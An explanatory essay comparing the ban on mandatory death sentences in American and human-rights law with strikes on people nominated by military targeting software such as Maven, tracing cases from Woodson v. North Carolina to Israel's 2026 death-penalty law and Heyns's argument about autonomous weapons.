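# Individualized determination in death-penalty law as an analogy for AI-assisted targeting

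## A death sentence and an approved strike

In American death-penalty law, an individualized determination is a decision that takes account of a person's own character, record and circumstances, not only their membership in a category. The U.S. Supreme Court has required it since *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), when it struck down a mandatory death sentence, which the law imposes automatically on everyone guilty of a defined offence. Decades later, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, compared such sentences with killing by autonomous weapons because in both, someone fixes a rule in advance and nobody considers the person who dies under it. The comparison can extend to a practice armies already use, in which software proposes a target and an officer approves the strike.

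### From charge to execution

A capital case begins like any other prosecution, with an arrest, a charge and pre-trial hearings. At some point before trial, the prosecutor announces an intention to seek death. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Stages in a Capital Case* describes how, during jury selection in these cases, lawyers ask each candidate about the death penalty and the judge typically dismisses those who oppose it. The trial starts with a guilt phase, in which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the crime. If the jury convicts, a penalty phase follows, with its own evidence and argument.

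These hearings involve two legal decisions. The eligibility stage determines whether the defendant belongs to the class of people whom the state may sentence to death. The selection stage determines whether an eligible defendant should receive that sentence. A murder conviction alone does not settle eligibility. Most states list "aggravating" circumstances in their statutes and, according to Justia's *Implementation of Procedural Requirements*, require a finding of at least one before a defendant can be sentenced to death. That finding may come in either phase of the trial.

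The U.S. Supreme Court case *Tuilaepa v. California* (1994) shows the sequence. In October 1986, Tuilaepa and an accomplice walked into a bar in Long Beach with a .22-caliber rifle and began robbing the customers. When a customer named Melvin Whiddon knocked the accomplice down, Tuilaepa shot Whiddon dead and wounded three other people. California law at the time listed 19 special circumstances that could make a first-degree murderer eligible for death, and the prosecution charged one of them, murder during a robbery. The jury convicted Tuilaepa and found the special circumstance true, which made him eligible. In the penalty phase, the judge told the jurors to consider a list of subjects that included the circumstances of the crime, any other violent criminal activity and the defendant's age. They chose death unanimously. The jurors had no instructions on how much weight to give each subject,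 and the Court held that none were required.

Eligibility thus depends on a factual question, such as whether the killing happened during a robbery. Selection is much more open. The prosecution can point to the defendant's record or the cruelty of the crime, and relatives of the victim can describe their loss. The defence can offer mitigating evidence, which is anything about the offender or the offence that could lead a sentencer to choose less than death, such as a mental impairment or a deprived childhood. The law separates the two stages, but Lynch argues in *Double Duty*, a study of California's system, that jurors who make both decisions cannot easily keep them apart. Sometimes different juries make the two decisions. In the companion case to Tuilaepa's, one jury convicted Proctor and found three special circumstances. The penalty phase ended in a mistrial, and a new jury in another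 county heard the evidence on sentence and chose death.

Every death sentence is open to review before it is carried out. The state's highest criminal court first reviews the conviction and the sentence, and in most states it does so even if the prisoner never asks, as Capital Punishment in Context's *Legal Remedies Available to Death Sentenced Individuals* notes. This direct appeal deals mainly with procedural errors at the trial. In a further round in the state courts, the prisoner can raise matters outside the trial record, such as incompetent defence work or misconduct by the prosecutor. The prisoner can then seek federal habeas corpus, in which a federal judge decides whether the imprisonment is lawful; Congress narrowed this review in 1996. Finally, a governor, or the President in federal cases, can reduce the sentence through clemency. The whole process can take decades, according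 to FindLaw. Tuilaepa's direct appeal alone ended with the Supreme Court's ruling, nearly eight years after the shooting.

### From intelligence to attack

Armies also have written procedures for choosing and attacking targets. The US manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), sets out the basic sequence. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's account of internal documents, as relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

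Suppose analysts come to believe, from intercepted calls and drone video, that a man commands a rocket unit. The commander of the operation has already issued objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets. A staff member nominates the man, and analysts open an electronic folder for the intelligence, plans and legal notes on him. Once the folder meets a set standard, he goes onto a list of candidates.

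Two checks follow. In the first, vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the target is what the nominating staff believe it is. Vetting is optional. The commander requests it when the risk of a mistake is high, and the agencies' answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack. In the second, validation, a board or similar body normally checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire) and the law of war (the treaties and customs that govern how armies fight). Staffs also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools.

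Planners then match a weapon to the target and choose a point of aim. Trained staff estimate the collateral damage, including the likely harm to civilians nearby. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision and approves a list of targets in order of priority. For aircraft, this planning cycle takes 72 hours. *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), suggests that software could greatly shorten it. A crew carries out the attack, and assessors then judge whether it had the intended effect and whether to strike again.

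A target that turns up unexpectedly goes through a faster version of this process, usually during the current day's operations. The steps are to find, fix, track, target and engage it.

American doctrine defines a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary". NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, explicitly includes persons and groups of people in its definition. The United States has formally reserved its position on that wording as too broad, although its own manual counts the core leadership of an insurgency among the parts of an enemy system that planners may study.

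### Whom an army may attack

Validation depends on the man's legal category, and the law of war has only a few. A combatant is a member of a state's armed forces, apart from medical and religious staff. The enemy may attack combatants at any time in an armed conflict, even when they are asleep. Lawyers call this status-based targeting because it depends on membership of the enemy's fighting forces, not on what the person is doing at that moment. In return, captors must treat combatants as prisoners of war and may not prosecute them merely for having fought.

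Members of organized armed groups, such as an insurgent movement, do not have that immunity from prosecution in a civil war, but many states still treat them as open to attack because they are members. The definition of membership is disputed. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts only people with a continuous combat function, which includes a group's fighters but generally not its accountants and cooks. The United States defines membership more broadly.

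Everyone else is a civilian, and an attacker may not aim at civilians. An attack on a lawful target may still kill some if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities, say by planting a bomb on a road, loses protection from attack only while participating. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, also requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

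The remaining category overrides the others. A fighter is out of the fight if he clearly surrenders, if the enemy has captured him, or if he cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. Attacking him is then a crime, though he loses this protection if he resumes fighting or tries to escape. The rocket commander may therefore go from lawful target to protected person within five minutes, even though his name, rank and record have not changed.

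### Where the software enters

Military staffs use software mostly near the start of the sequence, when they are still looking for possible targets. The relevant software is a classifier, which scores people or objects by how closely their data match a category, such as membership in an armed group. Developers train it on examples that people have already sorted. It then gives each new case a score, usually between 0 and 1.

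Someone still has to turn scores into nominations, usually by setting a threshold score above which a case goes forward. In an invented example, a classifier scores 10,000 telephone users in a city. With the threshold at 0.9 the staff get 100 names, and at 0.7 they get 600. The extra 500 people are on the list because the staff lowered the threshold, not because of anything new they did or any new information about them. The staff can also skip the threshold and work down from the highest score until they run out of analysts or aircraft.

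A ranked list may order targets by their value, while a classifier's score concerns whether a target's label is right. The main American system, Maven Smart System, gathers intelligence from many sources and displays it to targeting staffs. Commanders can use it to generate lists by type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and to rank them by strategic importance, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A man can therefore rank first even when the evidence for his label is rather thin.

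Much of what the public knows about Maven concerns its labeling of objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Maven's image-recognition models label possible targets in live drone and satellite video, and how people can check the labels. Reporters have described an Israeli system, Lavender, that scored individual people in Gaza.

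These tools let fewer people process more targets in less time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 soldiers in one American corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command responsible, wrote that year that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

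That assurance describes a machine-nominated target, meaning a person whom software proposes for attack and whom a human must approve before anyone fires. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) gives the example of a drone that circles over a battlefield, identifies a target by algorithm and fires a missile at it. People designed the drone and sent it there, but nobody decided on that particular target. When decision-support software proposes a target, a person does make that decision, at least nominally, and can refuse to approve the attack.

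The border is less settled in policy. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a US House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, out of concern about how AI might generate target lists.

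### The two decisions side by side

The table sets an ordinary capital case beside a strike on a machine-nominated person.

| | Death sentence | Approved strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | To punish a past crime | To weaken an enemy's ability to fight |
| What is known of the person | Identity, the proven crime, any criminal record, and whatever life history the defence presents | Anything from a long file under a name to a location, a pattern of behaviour and a score |
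| Who decides | A jury, or in some cases a judge | A commander, with advice from analysts and a lawyer |
| Time available | Months or years before trial, then often decades of appeals | 72 hours in the standard air planning cycle, sometimes after long intelligence work; far less for an unexpected target |
| Chance to answer | A lawyer, witnesses and a plea for mercy | No hearing; a fighter may be able to surrender |
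| Review afterwards | Appeals, habeas corpus and clemency, all before the execution | Damage assessment and sometimes an investigation, both after the attack |

American courts developed individualized determination for death sentences, where the state already holds a convicted prisoner. The question is how much of that standard can apply to killing enemy fighters in war.

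## What American law requires before a death sentence

Before 1972, American juries in capital cases usually chose between death and prison with no legal standard to guide them. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that death sentences reached this way were cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. Each of the five justices in the majority wrote his own opinion. William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall thought the death penalty unconstitutional in every case. Potter Stewart objected that so few people convicted of grave crimes were sentenced to death, and for so little discernible reason, that receiving the sentence was like being struck by lightning.

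The ruling stopped capital sentencing across the country, and states that wanted to resume it had to work out what the justices would accept. Georgia, Florida and Texas passed laws that guided the choice between life and death. Ten states, by Justice William Rehnquist's account, made the death penalty mandatory for certain crimes. The Court ruled on both kinds of law on July 2, 1976.

The leading case on guided discretion was *Gregg v. Georgia*. Georgia's jurors could impose death only if they found at least one of ten aggravating circumstances, such as killing for money. The statute listed no mitigating circumstances, and jurors could choose life even if the defence had offered none. *Preserving Precedent on Capital Mitigation*, an essay by a law professor at DePaul University, recounts that Gregg argued this freedom to show mercy was itself arbitrary. Stewart answered that one jury's mercy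 did not invalidate another defendant's death sentence, provided the system as a whole did not create a substantial risk of arbitrary death sentences. The Court also upheld Florida's law, and a Texas law under which jurors had to predict whether the defendant would be violent in future. It struck down the automatic death sentences of North Carolina and Louisiana.

### The case against automatic sentences

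The North Carolina case began with a robbery on June 3, 1974. James Woodson had been drinking heavily. According to the prosecution's evidence, Luby Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him, to sober him up and make him come along. Woodson kept lookout from the car with a rifle while Waxton and a third man, Leonard Tucker, went into a convenience store. Waxton shot the cashier dead at point-blank range. Tucker and the fourth robber pleaded guilty to lesser offences and testified for the prosecution, and Tucker received a prison sentence of 20 to 30 years. Woodson maintained that Waxton had coerced him and refused to plead guilty. The jury convicted both Woodson and Waxton of first-degree murder. State law prescribed death for everyone convicted of that crime, so both men were sentenced to death.

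In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), five U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to set the sentences aside. Stewart, Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens wrote the lead opinion. It was a plurality opinion, meaning that it had the support of the largest group on the winning side but not of a majority of the Court. Brennan and Marshall cast the other two votes because they believed every death sentence is unconstitutional. The plurality gave three separate reasons.

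The plurality began with the history of mandatory death sentences, which every state had for certain crimes when the states ratified the Eighth Amendment in 1791. Jurors disliked these laws almost from the outset, and some refused to convict people who were plainly guilty. Pennsylvania responded in 1794 by dividing murder into degrees and keeping automatic death only for the first. Most states copied it, but some juries still refused to convict. Starting with Tennessee in 1838, legislatures began to let juries choose the sentence, and by 1963 every jurisdiction with automatic death for murder had abandoned it, apart from a few obscure or narrow statutes. The plurality also noted that in Washington, D.C., which kept the automatic sentence until 1962, juries convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between July 1953 and February 1960. Where juries could choose, they generally imposed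 death in fewer than a fifth of capital murder cases. The plurality concluded that Americans had rejected automatic death sentences, which therefore fell outside contemporary standards of decency.

Rehnquist, dissenting, read the same history differently. Because verdicts had to be unanimous, he argued, one juror could block a conviction that the other eleven wanted. Some legislators had abandoned automatic death sentences because too many murderers were going free, not because they thought the sentences cruel. And ten states had just brought them back. The plurality replied that those states were only trying to save the death penalty after *Furman*. North Carolina supported this in its own brief, where it told the Court that the legislature had removed all discretion in order to defeat a challenge based on that case. This is a good reply about the ten states. Rehnquist's point about motives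 is harder to answer, because a lawmaker who wanted more convictions and one who wanted fewer executions would have voted for the same reform.

The plurality's next reason was that the North Carolina law had hidden the jury's discretion without removing it. A jury that thought a guilty man should live could still acquit him or convict him of a lesser crime. Juries in Massachusetts and Connecticut had done this for many years, returning verdicts of second-degree murder to avoid the automatic sentence. Juries were now choosing between life and death when they decided guilt, with no standard to guide the choice and no way for an appeal court to check it. The plurality said the new statutes had "simply papered over" the problem that *Furman* identified, and that who died might now depend on which juries were willing to break the law. Rehnquist countered that the Court was itself making executions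 a matter of chance, since a man whose death sentence was void in North Carolina could be executed on identical evidence in Georgia.

The plurality's last reason was that North Carolina's procedure left no room for anything about the defendant's character, his record or the particular crime that might call for mercy. It treated convicted people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The plurality accepted that outside capital cases, fitting a sentence to the offender was "enlightened policy" and not a constitutional duty. But it reasoned that because death is final, there is a greater need for reliability in deciding that it is the right punishment in a specific case. Getting the facts of the crime right is not enough, because people who agreed on what Woodson did that night could still disagree about whether he should die for it.

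The historical argument concerns American juries and legislatures, and the argument about hidden discretion concerns how juries behave. Only the argument about the individual is a general objection to killing by category, and it is the one courts developed in later cases.

### How far the rule reaches

Louisiana's narrower law imposed death automatically for only five kinds of killing. It also required judges to tell every jury in these cases about second-degree murder and manslaughter, even when no evidence supported those verdicts. In *Roberts v. Louisiana* (1976), the same three justices wrote that a tighter definition of the crime still left no way to consider the offender, and that the instruction practically invited jurors to ignore the evidence. A second case of the same name, in 1977, concerned the murder of a police officer. The Court agreed that the victim's job could count in favour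 of a death sentence, but objected that the statute made no allowance for facts such as the killer's youth or lack of a criminal record.

Ohio's death-penalty law let a judge spare a defendant, but only for one of three reasons listed in the statute. Sandra Lockett had helped in a pawnshop robbery and was waiting in the getaway car when an accomplice shot the owner. Her lack of any intent to kill and her minor part in the crime were not on the list, so the judge sentenced her to death. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), a plurality of the Supreme Court held that the sentencer must be free to consider "any aspect of a defendant's character or record", and any circumstance of the offence, that the defence offers as a reason for a lesser sentence.

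*Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982) applied the rule to a judge's reasoning. Monty Lee Eddings was 16 when he shot a highway patrol officer. The sentencing judge considered his youth but believed the law barred him from considering the boy's violent upbringing. A majority of the Court adopted *Lockett* and sent the case back. A judge may give a bad childhood little weight but may not refuse to consider it.

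Later rulings clarified what it means to "consider" mitigating evidence. Under *Skipper v. South Carolina* (1986), a defendant can rely on good behaviour in jail after the arrest. In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), Texas jurors had heard about the defendant's intellectual disability and abuse as a child, but the set questions they had to answer to decide the sentence gave them no proper way to act on that evidence. The Court held that hearing the evidence was not enough. A state also cannot require jurors to agree on each mitigating fact before any of them may use it, because a single juror could then block evidence that the other eleven believed, according to Justia's commentary on the Eighth Amendment.

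The hardest test of individualized sentencing was the prisoner who kills while serving a life sentence. The *Woodson* plurality had deliberately left this case open, and life prisoners were the only group for whom automatic death sentences had survived in practice. In 1970, five of the more than 550 people on American death rows were there under a mandatory statute, and all five were Californian life prisoners convicted of assault. The argument for an automatic sentence is strongest here because a man who will never leave prison has little to fear from another prison term, and a court may seem to need no information about him beyond his two grave convictions.

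In *Sumner v. Shuman* (1987), the Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. Raymond Shuman was serving life without parole in Nevada when he killed another inmate. The majority reasoned that little can be learned about either crime from the fact that a life prisoner committed murder. A person can be serving life for a minor part in someone else's killing, and a prison murder can follow provocation or threats. Nevada could still deter and punish such killings, because a jury could still choose a death sentence. So even a very narrow category, defined entirely by a person's own proven crimes, could not replace a decision about that person.

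After *Shuman*, the rule is that before anyone is sentenced to death, the sentencer must be able to hear and act on whatever the defence offers about the person or the crime as a reason for a lesser sentence.

### What the rule leaves open

Under the *Lockett* rule, a judge must consider mitigating evidence but may still impose a death sentence. Joseph Smith and a friend robbed and killed a man in Alabama in 1997, beating him and attacking him with a power saw. At the sentencing, Smith's lawyers offered evidence of his bad upbringing and low intelligence. The judge considered both, decided that neither excused the crime, and sentenced him to death, as Justice Clarence Thomas recounts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Smith had no ground to challenge that reasoning under *Lockett*. Federal courts later set the sentence aside under *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), which bars states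 from executing anyone with an intellectual disability, whatever the crime.

*Atkins* shows that the Court allows some categorical rules. A state may exclude a whole class of people from execution without assessing each person individually, and it must exclude some classes. It may also use categories at the eligibility stage. But it may not sentence someone to death solely because they belong to a category.

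States can require a death sentence as long as the jury weighs the evidence first. Pennsylvania's law told jurors to impose death if they unanimously found at least one aggravating circumstance and no mitigating ones. The Court upheld it in *Blystone v. Pennsylvania* (1990) because the jury had been free to consider all the mitigating evidence. In *Kansas v. Marsh* (2006), five justices went further and upheld a statute that required death even when jurors found the aggravating and mitigating circumstances exactly balanced. David Souter, in dissent, thought it absurd to require an execution when the case for it did not outweigh the case against it.

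These laws and North Carolina's all contain the word "shall" or something like it, but they differ in what a jury could do after a guilty verdict. If Woodson had been tried in Kansas, his jury would have heard about the drinking, the blow to the face and the threat, and could have spared him if it decided that these outweighed the robbery. In North Carolina, a jury that had found him guilty had no lawful way to act on the same conclusion.

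States have other ways to limit what mitigating evidence achieves:

- They can make the defendant prove the mitigating facts.
- They can tell jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment" or sympathy unconnected to the evidence.
- They can refuse to let a convicted person use the sentencing hearing to present new alibi evidence, because the trial has already settled who committed the crime.

A court, rather than the original jury, may be the last to weigh the evidence. James McKinney won a ruling that Arizona's courts had wrongly ignored his post-traumatic stress disorder. Arizona's supreme court then reweighed the evidence itself, and in 2020 the US Supreme Court held that the state court could do this without a new jury, according to the National Association for Public Defense.

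The rule also governs only the sentencing decision. Woodson's lawyers had argued that discretion existed throughout the process, including in the prosecutor's choice of whom to charge and whose plea to accept. The prosecutor had let Tucker plead guilty to lesser crimes but refused Waxton the same deal without giving a reason. The Court had already rejected that kind of argument in *Gregg*. A defendant may therefore face a capital trial because of a choice the prosecutor did not have to explain, as long as the sentencer can consider him as an individual when deciding the sentence.

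The requirement largely disappears outside capital cases. Ronald Harmelin, who had no earlier felony convictions, received a mandatory sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), he asked the Court to extend individual consideration to the harshest prison sentence, but five justices refused because they considered death different from every other punishment.

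The main exception is for children. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) banned mandatory life without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. The majority reasoned that this sentence, like death, removes all hope of release, and that imposing it automatically ignores the immaturity that makes young offenders less to blame. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), Brett Jones, who was 15 when he killed his grandfather, argued that a judge must first find him permanently incorrigible, meaning beyond any hope of reform. The Court disagreed, six to three, holding that it was enough that the judge could consider his youth and choose a lesser sentence. The judge did not have to explain the decision on the record. *Jones* is not a death-penalty case, but it shows the present Court requiring only an opportunity for individual consideration, without checking how well the sentencer uses it.

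### Why it is not quite "due process"

People often, and understandably, call these requirements due process. The Eighth Amendment originally restrained only the federal government. As the Congressional Research Service notes, it binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, which also forbids them to take life, liberty or property "without due process of law".

The rule about individual consideration comes from the ban on cruel and unusual punishments, not from the guarantee of due process. In *McGautha v. California* (1971), prisoners argued that letting juries choose death without standards violated due process, and they lost. A year later, in *Furman*, prisoners won by arguing that their death sentences were cruel and unusual punishment. Woodson had a lawyer, a jury and a chance to testify, and the Court did not find that his trial on the charge was unfair. It held his sentence unconstitutional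 because nobody could consider him as an individual before imposing it.

Due process adds other protections, such as the standard of proof at trial. If prosecutors argue for death by saying the defendant will be dangerous, and the alternative is life without parole, the jury must learn that he would never be released. Due process can also forbid evidence so prejudicial that it makes the whole trial unfair. That was the issue in the case of Brenda Andrew, an Oklahoma prisoner whose prosecutors had told jurors about her sex life and clothing. Her January 2025 win was one of four decisions for capital prisoners that year, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

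A state could satisfy due process and still violate the Eighth Amendment, or the other way around. An automatic death sentence would be unconstitutional under *Woodson* even if the procedure leading to it were perfect. A sentencing hearing open to every kind of mitigating evidence would still violate due process if the prosecution introduced evidence that made it unfair. Due process also applies when the government takes a person's life, liberty or property, while the Eighth Amendment clause behind *Woodson* covers only punishments.

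### Whether the rule will last

Some justices have wanted to abandon the requirement of individualized sentencing for decades. In *Walton v. Arizona* (1990), Antonin Scalia announced that he would no longer enforce *Woodson* and *Lockett*, because he thought open-ended mercy was incompatible with the consistency that *Furman* required. Clarence Thomas took a similar view in 1993. His majority opinion in *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022) upheld a judge's decision to exclude mitigating evidence in the trial of the surviving Boston Marathon bomber. The defence had wanted to show that the bomber's older brother had earlier committed three murders, as evidence that the brother was domineering. A footnote mentioned the argument that the Eighth Amendment concerns the character of a punishment and not the process behind it. The opinion did not adopt that argument, but The Marshall Project (2024)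 reported concern that defendants could lose the right to tell juries their life stories.

Thomas went further in May 2026, when the Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith*, a case it had taken to decide how judges should treat several IQ scores from one prisoner, without deciding that question. In dissent, he called for the Court to overrule *Atkins*. He wrote that the Eighth Amendment originally covered only cruel and unusual methods of punishment, such as torture. If that is right, *Woodson* is wrong too, since hanging or lethal injection is the same method whether or not a jury has considered the prisoner. No other justice joined his opinion, but he cited a majority decision in support, *Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), in which the Court refused to use the Eighth Amendment to block penalties for sleeping in public places.

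A 2025 Florida law conflicts directly with *Woodson*. It requires a death sentence for any "unauthorized alien" convicted of a capital felony, according to the text published by the Florida Senate. President Trump had ordered federal prosecutors to seek death in similar cases, but the Miami Herald noted that his order left the choice of sentence to the jury. Supporters of Florida's proposal thought the Supreme Court might revisit its ban on mandatory death sentences, the Florida television station WFTV reported. In July 2026 the State Attorney's office for Florida's Fifth Judicial Circuit announced, in *Death Penalty Sought Against Unauthorized Alien Indicted for Murder*, that it was seeking death under the new law. No court appears to have ruled on the law yet.

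Similarly, seven states now authorize the death penalty for crimes in which nobody is killed, mainly the rape of children. Hands Off Cain (2026), a group that campaigns against the death penalty, sees these laws as an explicit effort to make the Supreme Court reconsider a 2008 precedent.

Florida's law may be a poor means of overturning *Woodson*, though. Lower courts must follow the precedent, so they should strike the law down, and the Supreme Court could simply decline to hear the state's appeal. If it took the case, it could avoid reconsidering *Woodson* by ruling that a state may not single out immigrants for a harsher sentence.

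Recent votes do not suggest that a majority of the Court is eager to overturn its precedents on individualized sentencing. The four wins for prisoners in 2025 rested almost entirely on narrow procedural grounds, so they are little guide to the future of *Lockett*. In June 2026 the Court refused Alabama's request to lift an order against one of the state's methods of execution, and only Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch recorded their dissent, according to the ABA Journal. The ban on automatic death sentences will probably survive the next few years. The Court is more likely to keep narrowing what counts as mitigating evidence and how far appeal courts will protect it, as it did in *Tsarnaev*.

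## The argument from automatic death sentences to machine-nominated strikes

Heyns took his comparison from a rule in human-rights law (the treaties and customs that protect individuals against states) rather than from the similar rule in *Woodson*. The human-rights rule is easier to extend from death sentences to battlefield killings because it rests on the right to life, which, unlike the Eighth Amendment clause behind *Woodson*, also covers killings unrelated to punishment.

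### Automatic sentences in human-rights law

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined, prohibits arbitrary deprivation of life, the term lawyers use for any killing that violates the right to life. People can bring complaints against a government to the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts, if that government has accepted the procedure. Eversley Thompson brought one from prison in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

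A court there had convicted Thompson in 1995 of murdering a four-year-old girl, and death was the automatic sentence for murder. The police said he had confessed to sexually abusing her and throwing her into the sea. Thompson said they had beaten him and given him electric shocks. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication No. 806/1998* (2000) describes his sworn statement that guards took him to the gallows in September 1999, and that his lawyer won a stay fifteen minutes before the hanging was due.

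The government replied that its law was already selective, because the automatic death sentence applied to murder, the most serious crime known to law, and not to manslaughter. It added that Thompson had received a fair trial and an appeal, and that the Governor-General could still pardon him. The Committee still found for Thompson. In paragraph 8.2 of its decision, it objected that the sentence depended solely on the category of crime, "without regard to the defendant's personal circumstances" or those of the offence. The chance of a pardon did not answer this objection, because officials who decide on mercy may weigh many other considerations, and their decision is no substitute for a court's review of the whole case. The Committee therefore concluded that executing Thompson would be an arbitrary deprivation of his life.

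Lord Colville, dissenting, complained that the majority had not looked at Thompson's personal circumstances either. He was right, but the ruling did not depend on them. Thompson won because no judge had the power to consider mitigating facts, and he did not have to show that any existed. So a person can object to the way a state decided to kill him even if a better procedure would have led to the same sentence. The analogy with war needs this kind of objection because it has to work for people whom an army may lawfully attack.

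Courts in several countries reached similar results on other legal grounds. In *Mithu v. State of Punjab* (1983), the Supreme Court of India struck down the automatic death sentence for life prisoners who commit murder, four years before the American ruling in *Shuman* on the same class of prisoners. The judges relied on the constitutional rights to life and equality, and saw no good reason to treat every murder by a life prisoner as worse than other murders. In the Caribbean, most of the judges on the regional appeal court held the automatic sentence unconstitutional in *Spence v. Queen Hughes v. Queen* (2001), which concerned two men sentenced in Saint Vincent and Saint Lucia.

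*Reyes v. The Queen* (2002) came from Belize, where Patrick Reyes had shot two people dead. Belize had limited its automatic death sentence to certain kinds of murder, including murder by shooting. The Privy Council in London, then the country's final court of appeal, held that a defendant must have the chance to persuade a court that death would be disproportionate in his own case. Lord Bingham wrote that refusing him that chance denied his basic humanity. The court relied on the ban on inhuman punishment, so *Reyes* is closer to *Woodson* than to *Thompson*.

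The Human Rights Committee restated its position in General Comment 36 (2018), its guidance to governments on the right to life. Paragraph 37 requires the sentencing court to consider the offender's personal circumstances and the particular offence. It treats mandatory death sentences as arbitrary when they leave courts no discretion, and it again rejects the possibility of a pardon as a substitute for judicial discretion.

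### Israel's law of 2026

On March 30, 2026, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law that comes close to this line. Israel has executed only two people in its history, the second in 1962. Military courts in the occupied West Bank could already impose death for intentional killing, but only if three senior officers all agreed.

The new wording appears in *Death Penalty for Terrorists Law, 5786–2026* (2026), an unofficial translation by Adalah, a legal centre that is challenging the law in court. A West Bank resident who intentionally kills someone in an act of terrorism "shall be sentenced to death, and this punishment only". The rule does not apply to Israeli citizens or residents. If the military court finds special circumstances, it may impose life imprisonment instead, but it must record its reasons.

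The judges can therefore still choose between two sentences, but the law favours death, and they must give special reasons only if they spare the defendant. Two of the three judges can impose death even if the prosecution has not asked for it, and the military commander can no longer commute the sentence. The execution must take place within 90 days of the final judgment, although the prime minister can ask the court for delays of up to 180 days in total. By contrast, Israel's civilian courts may impose either death or life imprisonment, with no default, for an intentional killing meant to negate the existence of the state.

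An earlier version of the bill gave military judges no choice of sentence. The life-imprisonment option came later. KSL's *Israel passes death penalty law for Palestinians convicted of lethal attacks* cites Israeli media reports that Prime Minister Netanyahu had asked for parts of the bill to be softened to limit the reaction abroad. The Israeli law professors Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Cruel and Unusual*, call the resulting law "semi-mandatory" and think Israel's Supreme Court might regard a default death sentence as bordering on arbitrary.

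The law leaves courts some discretion, so it does not violate the plainest wording of General Comment 36. How much discretion they have depends on the word "special", which the text does not define. If judges may count a defendant's youth or minor part in an attack as special circumstances, the exception could work much like an American penalty phase. If the circumstances must be very rare, judges would have to impose death on a defendant with an ordinary claim to mercy, even if they thought prison was the right punishment. That would be hard to reconcile with the Committee's demand that courts consider each offender. In *Israel discriminatory death penalty bill passes* (2026), Human Rights Watch describes the exception as covering "unspecified exceptional cases" and objects that this limits judicial discretion.

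The army put the rule into force in the West Bank on May 17 through an order signed by the regional commander. PCATI's *Death Penalty Regime* (2026), a leaflet from an Israeli anti-torture group, points out that the order also covers killings meant to negate the military commander's authority, which the Knesset's law did not mention.

Military prosecutors filed the first indictment on November 30, charging Qadri Samara, 37, with fatally shooting Netanel Shukrun at a spring near the settlement of Neve Tzuf in September. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Adalah petitions High Court to stop prosecution under death penalty law*, they allege that he had an ideological motive, intended to frighten the public, and aimed to negate Israel's existence or the commander's authority, but no court has convicted him.

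Israel Katz, the defence minister, welcomed the case and argues in The Straits Times' *Israel to seek death penalty for Palestinian, in first case* (2026) that death should be the rule, not the exception, for attackers who kill "in cold blood". Supporters also say that long prison terms fail to deter attacks because Israel has released many prisoners in exchange for hostages. But legal scholars cited in Karmel's *Experts say death penalty law discriminatory and drastic, but not necessarily doomed* (2026) say that the Knesset had no evidence that the death penalty deters attacks, and that most attackers already expect to die. A spokesperson for Itamar Ben-Gvir, the minister who promoted the law, told Karmel that the Knesset's legal adviser had approved it and every security body had supported it.

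The petitioners' main objection is that the law discriminates, because it will apply almost entirely to Palestinians. They also argue that it violates the right to life and that a defendant facing a default death sentence may plead guilty to a crime he did not commit. On December 1 the High Court declined to suspend the law immediately. It gave the other side 14 days to respond, and The Jerusalem Post's *High Court leaves Israel’s new death penalty framework in force for now* gives January 17, 2027 as the date for the main hearing. The state had already promised to alert the court before sentencing arguments begin in any case under the law, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (2026).

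If Samara's judges convict him, death will be the default sentence, which they can override by giving reasons. An officer who receives a machine's nomination for a strike could be in a similar position if he must explain a refusal but not an approval.

### Heyns's comparison

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns asks whether machines can choose targets as well as people do, and whether they should be allowed to even if they can. He draws the comparison with mandatory death sentences in answering the second question, where he assumes that the weapon strikes someone an army may attack under the law of war.

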